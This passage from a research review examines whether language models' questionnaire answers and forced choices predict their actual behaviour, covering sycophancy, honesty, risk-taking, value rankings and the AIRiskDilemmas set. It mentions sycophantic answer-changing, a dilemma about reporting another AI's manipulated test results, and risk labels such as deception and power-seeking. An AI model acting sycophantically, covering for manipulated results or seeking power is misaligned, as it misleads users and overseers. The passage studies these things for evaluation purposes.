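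For each task, the researchers wrote questions about two policies: avoiding losses and seeking gains in the card game, and judging independently and deferring when uncertain in the sycophancy task. Each model answered questions about each policy in separate runs, under 27 combinations of settings, which gave about 54 observations per model. For each model separately, the researchers then correlated its ratings with how closely its behaviour matched the policy in the questions.

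When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, answers correlated with behaviour at an average of .40 across risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty, close to the human benchmark of .47 for intentions. In the same setup, the Big Five trait that best predicted behaviour on each task had a correlation of only .06 or .07. Of 88 correlations with Big Five traits, three were significant, fewer than the about four expected by chance.

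Rating scales can therefore carry information about behaviour. But this doesn't rule out the scales as a cause of the failures in comparisons between models, because a tendency to give high ratings cancels out when researchers compare a model only with itself.

The comparison with the Big Five is also uneven, because the specific questions put a policy into the conversation just before the task and the Big Five questions don't. Kocielnik and colleagues accept this imbalance as inherent to specific questions, but it means that the higher correlation for those questions could come from the model's knowledge of its own tendencies or from the text it has just read.

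Their scatter plots for sycophancy and honesty fit the second explanation better. The observations form two clusters, one for each policy, with no clear trend inside either, so most of the correlation comes from the difference between the two policies. Only the card game shows a gradual relationship, in which runs with higher ratings for a policy also follow it more closely.

The researchers also tested whether a bigger difference in ratings between the two policies, under the same settings, went with a bigger difference in behaviour. The correlation was .46 for the card game and −.02 for sycophancy. It can't be interpreted for honesty, because the two honesty policies, stating calibrated confidence and keeping confidence stable, aren't opposites.

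### What happened in separate conversations

If a model's self-ratings correlate with its behaviour within one conversation, the model may have a stable tendency that shows up in both, or it may be acting in line with the questions and answers still in its context. If it has a stable tendency, the correlation should persist when the questionnaire and the task are in separate conversations.

The table uses the attitude questions for honesty and the intention questions for the other three tasks. The last column gives the correlation between a model's behaviour when the questionnaire is in the same conversation and its behaviour when it is not.

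| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Stability of the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | .67 | .53 | .45 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 | −.02 |
| Card game | .22 | .12 | .41 |
| Implicit bias | −.59 | −.66 | .98 |

The link disappeared for sycophancy, weakened somewhat for honesty and stayed negative for implicit bias. The drop in the card game was too small to be significant.

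Sycophancy is a clear case of the model being influenced by its context. Its self-ratings remained fairly similar across conversations, with a correlation of .59, but its behaviour changed. The averages over all models show how much the preceding text mattered:

| Before the task | Sycophancy task: answers changed to match the user | Card game: cards turned over |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about judging independently or avoiding losses | 0% | 8.1 |
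| Questions about deferring or seeking gains | 43% | 18.9 |
| Big Five questionnaire | 17% | 13.2 |
| No questionnaire | 55% | 8.9 |

Even the Big Five questionnaire, which is unrelated to either task, cut the share of changed answers from 55% to 17%. A safety assessor who gives a model a questionnaire before testing it for sycophancy in the same conversation could therefore seriously underestimate its sycophancy. Kocielnik and colleagues recommend separate conversations for this reason.

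Questions about deferring also reduced deference compared with no questionnaire, so the models can't simply have been following the policy mentioned in the questions. They may have rated deferring unfavourably and then stuck to that answer, or any questionnaire may have made them more careful. Researchers could test these explanations by inserting false answers into the conversation, as Sandhan and colleagues did with their personality questionnaire. If the behaviour followed the false answers, the models would be acting on what they appeared to have said. The questions alone would be enough to reduce deference if it stayed equally low whichever answers were inserted.

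Honesty is the best candidate for a stable tendency, but a few models account for most of the result. In separate conversations, the correlation between self-ratings and behaviour was .86 for Claude Haiku 4.5, .95 for Qwen3-235B and .97 for Llama 3.3 70B, but .15 or lower for seven of the other models. When all tasks were pooled, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation. The correlation for Qwen3-235B, the only model that stood out in the earlier study by Han and colleagues, fell from .72 to −.14.

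The way the implicit bias task was scored suggests a simple explanation for the negative correlation between models' stated intentions to be fair and their behaviour. The models' word associations are stereotyped whichever policy the questions describe. If a model rates the unbiased policy above the intuitive one, its behaviour will always match the policy it rated lower, and the correlation will be negative. This shows that the models' ratings are too favourable, but not that stronger intentions lead to more bias. Kocielnik and colleagues compare the result to people whose efforts to suppress a bias backfire, but average intention and average bias were practically unrelated across the 11 models (standardised slope −.03).

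### What the specific questions add for comparing models

People choosing between models need to know whether models with higher ratings behave differently. Answers to the specific questions predicted these differences only weakly, even in the same conversation. The standardised slopes between models, which are comparable to correlations, were .24 for intentions in the card game, .16 for intentions in the sycophancy task and .14 for attitudes in the honesty task. Only the first was statistically significant.

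One of the Big Five results was stronger. Models that rated themselves as more neurotic turned over fewer cards, as theory predicts, with a slope of .63. But openness had a slope of −.96 with implicit bias, the opposite of the direction the researchers expected. With 11 models and eight such comparisons, either result could easily be due to chance. Kocielnik and colleagues nevertheless suggest that self-ratings can help people select a model, but supporting that claim would require testing many more models.

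Giving the models a character didn't strengthen the link between self-ratings and behaviour either. When descriptions of 30 people replaced the varied settings, the models' self-ratings became more repeatable, and for openness the correlation between conversations rose from .01 to .61. But nine models had shown no clear link between ratings and behaviour in separate conversations, and none of them gained one. For honesty, the correlation even fell from .53 to .38.

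Similarly, Han and colleagues found that telling models to be agreeable sharply raised their self-rated agreeableness but had no measurable effect on sycophancy. An operator who gives a chatbot a character and checks the result with a questionnaire may therefore see the intended profile even if the chatbot gives in to users as often as before.

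## Whether choices between behaviours predict better

Since self-ratings of general tendencies have mostly failed to predict what models do, an obvious alternative is to describe a situation and have the model choose between two actions. The case for this rests on three claims:

1. Choices remove biases that ratings let in.
2. Those biases are the reason ratings predict behaviour so poorly.
3. A choice between described behaviours resembles the behaviour that researchers want to predict.

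Only the two claims about bias concern the response format. The resemblance comes from what an item describes, and a rating scale can describe the same things. Take a chatbot that grades school essays and finds a hidden cry for help in one of them:

| | General item | Concrete situation |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | "I put care above privacy", from 1 to 7 | "How likely are you to report this essay?", from 1 to 7 |
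| Choice | "Which matters more to you, privacy or care?" | "Would you report this essay or only grade it?" |

If concrete choices predict behaviour better than general ratings, the improvement could come from the format, the content or both.

### Whether removing bias improves prediction

Forced choice cancels out a tendency to agree with everything, and matched pairs reduce flattering answers, but choices also introduce position bias. Removing a bias improves prediction only if that bias was making prediction worse. Big Five ratings also failed to predict behaviour in Kocielnik and colleagues' comparisons within single models, where a constant bias cancels out. This is only weak evidence that such a bias wasn't the cause, because the ratings hardly varied.

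A study of people offers a more direct test. In *Controlling for Response Biases in Self-Report Scales*, psychology students in Madrid answered the same statements as ratings and as forced-choice pairs. The researchers scored 40 statements, eight for each Big Five trait, which formed 20 pairs. They also scored the ratings a second time with a statistical model that separates out agreement and socially desirable responding. They then compared all three sets of scores with the university entrance exam grades that 85 of the students reported:

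| Trait | Ratings | Ratings corrected for bias | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | .31 | .35 | .13 |
| Conscientiousness | .01 | −.01 | .12 |
| Extraversion | −.09 | −.06 | −.09 |
| Agreeableness | −.08 | −.02 | .02 |
| Emotional stability | −.02 | .04 | −.02 |

Neither format predicted grades better overall. Earlier research suggests that conscientious students get somewhat better grades, and only the forced-choice pairs showed a correlation of about the expected size. But with 85 students, that correlation of .12 has an interval from about −.10 to .32, so it is not distinguishable from the .01 for ratings. Openness predicted grades better when the students rated the statements. Correcting the ratings for bias raised the openness correlation slightly and left the others near zero, which suggests that bias was not the main obstacle.

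The pairs also gave less reliable scores, with reliabilities of .49 to .66 compared with .63 to .92 for the uncorrected ratings. The researchers point out that 20 choices carry less information than 40 ratings, and that response biases inflate the reliability of ratings somewhat. They suspect poor matching contributed to the weak result for openness, because openness statements differed more in desirability from their partners than conscientiousness statements did.

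Meta-analyses by Salgado and colleagues are more favourable to forced choice. In them, partly ipsative questionnaires had higher validity than questionnaires with single statements. But the meta-analyses pool different questionnaires, so the advantage could come from better statements rather than the format. It's also doubtful that respondents flattering themselves less explains the advantage, since Hough and Oswald concluded in 2008 that controlling for socially desirable responding doesn't improve prediction in real employment settings.

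*CurmElo*, a paper on ranking things by forced choice, reviews further human studies with conflicting results. One found that ratings of achievement motivation were more valid than choices, while others found that choices better predicted real-world outcomes. The paper also mentions evidence that people don't always consider both alternatives. Someone who picks the first appealing statement isn't making the comparison that the scoring depends on.

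### The same format with different content

Early studies that compared models' self-descriptions with their answers in concrete situations also changed the response format between the two. For *Is Self-knowledge and Action Consistent or Not*, volunteers supplied situations from their own lives for 180 questionnaire statements. Each situation had one action that fitted the statement and one that contradicted it. Five models rated the statements from 1 to 7 and, for each situation, placed themselves between the two actions on a 7-point scale.

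The rank correlation between the two sets of answers was .56 for GPT-4 and between .06 and .23 for the other four models, compared with an average of .78 for 16 people. For three of those four models, the two answers were within one point of each other on 51–53% of the items, and for the fourth, on 47%. Two random answers on a 7-point scale would be that close 39% of the time. These are old models, and action A was always the one that fitted the statement, so position bias may have affected the agreement.

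Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying AI Psychology*, compared the Big Five Inventory with free-text answers to five vignettes. Two language models scored the answers. Mixtral 8x7B scored 2 out of 5 for extraversion on the questionnaire and 5 on the vignettes. With so few vignettes, this gap could come from the particular story used.

Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) provide a cleaner test in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* because they kept the choice format and changed the content. They drew up 16 values, such as privacy, care and truthfulness, from principles published by Anthropic and OpenAI. In the abstract version, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 1,200 questions about which of two values is "more important to uphold". Researchers call the resulting ranking a model's stated preferences.

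In the concrete version, the models chose between two actions in each of 3,000 dilemmas called AIRiskDilemmas. In one, an AI system discovers that another AI has manipulated its test results, but reporting this would halt promising trials for terminally ill patients. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had labelled each action with the values that support it. When a model chose an action, that action's values won against those of the other action. The researchers turned these wins into Elo ratings, which are used in chess and are related to Bradley-Terry scores. The resulting ranking of values shows each model's revealed preferences.

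The two orders had a rank correlation of −.12 for GPT-4o and −.32 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With only 16 values, neither figure differs significantly from zero, so the orders are better described as unrelated than opposed. Both models put privacy 14th in the abstract questions and first in the dilemmas. The abstract questions and the dilemmas were both binary choices, so a change between ratings and choices can't explain the mismatch. Part of it may come from the labels, because one action can be labelled with several values, and choosing it counts as a win for all of them, even if the model chose it for only one.

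The content of the items also affects how well ratings predict behaviour. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* kept the rating scale but rewrote 84 questionnaire items to make the trait or value less obvious. For example, it replaced "is talkative" with a description of someone who keeps a conversation going after others have run out of things to say. On average, the models' ratings of the new items agreed better with their tendencies in replies to real queries.

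### Where scenario tests gain their stability

The supposed advantages of choices over ratings also need a fair comparison. Lee, Lim and colleagues built TRAIT, a test with 8,000 scenarios, in *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (2024). Each scenario has four options, two expressing a high level of a trait and two a low level. For example, they developed the statement "I'm outgoing and sociable" into a scenario about someone who walks to clear their mind and finds that inviting friends makes the walks less peaceful.

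Eight models, all now old, refused 54% of the items in the Big Five Inventory when they could answer freely, but only 3% of the scenarios. Changing the order of the options altered 62% of the answers to the inventory, 34% of the answers to the scenarios, and 37% of the answers to Anthropic-Eval, a set of self-descriptions that models answer with yes or no. The inventory's higher figure is not clear evidence in favour of choices between behaviours, because a 5-point scale gives an answer more ways to change. Averaged over changes in option order, instructions and wording, about 30% of answers on the Big Five changed for both the scenarios and the yes-or-no items. The scenarios were more stable on narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy, where 24% of answers changed, against 36% for the yes-or-no items.

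Lee and colleagues tested validity by telling the models to be high or low in a trait and checking whether the score moved in the instructed direction. It did in 78% of cases on the scenarios and 45% on the inventory. Scenario scores therefore respond better to instructions, but this doesn't show that they predict behaviour.

Individual scenarios also carry little information. TRAIT has five scenarios for each description of a trait, and for agreeableness the models split their answers three to two in 52% of cases. Random answers would split this way in 62.5% of cases. One choice therefore predicts the next poorly, so a test needs many of them.

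### Choices in dilemmas and harmful requests

Chiu and colleagues came closer to testing choices against separate behaviour. They compared the value ratings of 28 models with published scores on HarmBench, a benchmark that measures how well models resist harmful requests, such as for help with cybercrime or biological weapons. Six of the 16 values correlated significantly with the safety score:

| Value | Correlation with resistance to harmful requests |
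|---|---|
| Privacy | .51 |
| Truthfulness | .43 |
| Respect | .40 |
| Care | −.48 |
| Learning | −.49 |
| Sustainability | −.55 |

These correlations are moderate, and chance would produce about one significant result in 16 tests. The tests also aren't independent, because Elo ratings are relative and one value can rise only if others fall. Probably only sustainability would remain significant after a strict correction for 16 tests. Many of the models come from the same families, so the effective sample is smaller than 28.

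The value ratings may partly measure caution, which would be a simpler explanation for why caring models seem easier to misuse. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had also labelled the actions with risks, such as deception or seeking power. Actions that support learning often carried risk labels, and those that support truthfulness carried fewer. A model that avoids risky actions would therefore get a high rating for truthfulness and a low one for learning, whatever its priorities, and would probably also refuse harmful requests more often. Researchers could check this by testing whether a model's share of risky choices predicts its HarmBench score as well as the value ratings do.

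*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) measures misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what developers intend, as the share of dilemmas in which a model chooses a risky action. It includes every dilemma with at least one risky action, so a model that chose at random would score at least 50%. The measure counts choosing a risky action in a described dilemma as risky behaviour. To test whether the score predicts behaviour, researchers would still have to observe what the model does when it can act.

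Chiu and colleagues also report that values predict risky behaviour within the dilemmas. For each value, they divided the rate of a risk among chosen actions with that value by its rate among chosen actions without it. The ratio for truthfulness and power-seeking was 0.22. But the value and the risk are both labels on the same chosen action, so if truthful actions rarely carry the power-seeking label, even a model that chose at random would get a ratio well below 1. The HarmBench comparison avoids this problem because it uses different prompts and a different outcome.

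### What a neutral option changes

A forced choice produces an answer even when the model has no clear preference. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) examined how this affects the link between stated and revealed preferences. They gave 24 models the abstract comparisons and the dilemmas from Chiu and colleagues' study, sometimes adding "Equal Preference" and "Depends" as answer options. They excluded neutral answers when ranking the values.

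| Where the models could answer neutrally | Correlation between stated and revealed order |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | Very different between models, about .2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Only in the abstract questions | Generally higher, about .7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| In both | Near zero or negative for many models |

The models gave neutral answers to 48% to 100% of the abstract questions, which helps explain the first improvement. The 16 values form 120 pairs. Suppose a model has a firm preference in 40 of them and none in the other 80. If it must always choose, two-thirds of the wins and losses may depend on wording or position, and a neutral option removes those results.

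In the dilemmas, the neutral option had the opposite effect because some models chose it almost every time. If a model is neutral in nearly all the dilemmas, the remaining decisions are too few to rank 16 values reliably. The drop to zero therefore shows how little information remained after Mahajan and colleagues discarded the neutral answers, not that stated preferences are useless. Graded pairs lose less information, because the scoring model can use a middle answer as evidence that the two options are about equally attractive.

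How realistic it is to force a choice in the dilemmas depends on the behaviour being predicted. A chatbot advising a user can ask for details or suggest a third course, so "Depends" may be close to what it would normally write. An AI agent that must either submit a false report or refuse has no neutral answer, so a forced dilemma fits it better, although agents don't usually receive their options as a list either.

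The correlation of .7 is also between two sets of choices, so it isn't evidence about what models do outside such questions. Developers can't reliably raise it simply by adding a model's stated priorities to its prompt. When Mahajan and colleagues put each model's own ranking into its system prompt, the correlation often fell, and consistently so for the Claude models.

### Reply probabilities as implicit choices

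*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* uses a test closer to ordinary use. It compares questionnaire ratings with the probabilities that eight open models from the Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and GPT-OSS families assigned to prepared replies. There are five candidate replies to each of 104 real queries from chatbot logs and advice forums. The study identified the values and traits each reply expresses using responses from 681 people, who rated how similar each reply was to their own thinking and filled in short questionnaires. A reply counts as expressing benevolence, for instance, if the people who identified with it tended to score high on benevolence.

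The model never sees the five replies as a list. The researchers instead calculate the probability that it would write each one after the query. This amounts to an implicit choice. If the model could produce only reply $i$ or reply $j$ to query $s$, in proportion to their probabilities, it would produce reply $i$ with probability

$$\frac{P(i \mid s)}{P(i \mid s) + P(j \mid s)} = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_i} + e^{z_j}}, \qquad z_i = \log P(i \mid s)$$

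This is the Bradley-Terry formula, with the logarithm of each reply's probability as its score. Since the replies have no labels or positions, the usual position bias can't arise.

Two versions of the same questionnaire ordered a model's values or traits similarly, but the questionnaires agreed much less with the reply probabilities. The figures are rank correlations within each model, averaged over the eight models:

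| Comparison | Ten values | Big Five traits |
|---|---|---|
| Long and short questionnaire | .74 | .77 |
| Long questionnaire and reply probabilities | .31 | .26 |
| Short questionnaire and reply probabilities | .28 | .11 |

A tendency to give high ratings can't easily explain the disagreement on values. All the items in the values questionnaires are forward-keyed, so a constant tendency raises every value equally and leaves their order unchanged, unless ratings reach the top of the scale. Qwen3-30B gave five of the ten values the maximum average rating of 6, which erased any order among them. But average agreement was low across the panel, so removing this kind of bias would probably not have made the questionnaires good predictors.

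Reply probabilities are also a flawed measure, because a text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so longer replies get lower scores whatever they express. When the researchers divided each score by the number of tokens, the average correlations for values fell from .31 and .28 to −.04 and −.16. The gap between questionnaires and replies remained, but the order of values in the replies depends on how they are scored.

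Averaging can also distort the scores, because each value's score comes from a different set of 9 to 45 queries. A value gets a low score if its replies belong to queries where every reply is improbable. The implicit choice exists only between replies to the same query. Subtracting the average of each query's five replies before averaging by value would preserve that choice, and requires no new data.

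They checked whether the prepared replies resembled what the models would write freely. For each query, they had every model write ten replies at temperature 1, then ranked these and the five prepared replies by probability. The highest-ranked prepared reply had a median rank of 4 out of 15. If the prepared replies had been typical of the models' own, we would expect a median rank of 2.

The best candidate usually ranked first for four of the models, but its median rank was 11, the worst possible, for both Gemma 3 models. This means that in at least half of the queries, all ten of the model's free replies were more probable than any of the five candidates. Differences in length may also have affected these ranks. The researchers consider the check sufficient for ordering values, but acknowledge that it doesn't show how often a model would write such replies.

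Human data make it more likely that the candidate replies measure something. The researchers linked replies to values and traits using data from some people, then found that other people's questionnaire profiles predicted which replies they identified with. It was therefore reasonable to expect a similar link in models.

### The comparison that is missing

The tests on language models vary in what they treat as behaviour, and several compare one kind of prepared answer with another:

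| Study | Score | What it was compared with | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Is Self-knowledge and Action Consistent or Not* | Ratings of statements | Graded choices between actions | .06 to .56 within each model |
| Chiu and colleagues | Choices between actions | Resistance to harmful requests | .40 to .55 in size for six of 16 values, across models |
| Mahajan and colleagues | Choices between abstract values | Choices between actions | About .2 or .7 for one model, depending on the neutral option |
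| *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* | Ratings of statements | Probabilities of prepared replies | .11 to .31 on average within models |

None of these studies gives models the same statements in both rating and forced-choice formats and then compares both sets of scores with separately measured behaviour. Okada and colleagues used the same statements in both formats, but tested whether the scores recovered an assigned persona.

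A persona can change a model's questionnaire answers without changing its replies. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* tested seven models by telling them to answer as members of demographic groups, such as older or right-wing people. On the longer values questionnaire, the models' profiles shifted in roughly the same direction as real differences between such groups, with an average similarity of .60, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. For the reply probabilities, the average was −.03.

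Contreras's material would be a good start for the missing test. If the 25 models also answered the statements as graded pairs, researchers could correlate both the rating-scale and graded-pair scores with people's existing ratings of the models' replies. But even if the true correlation with behaviour were .40 for graded pairs and only .10 for rating scales, a sample of 25 models would often fail to show a significant difference.
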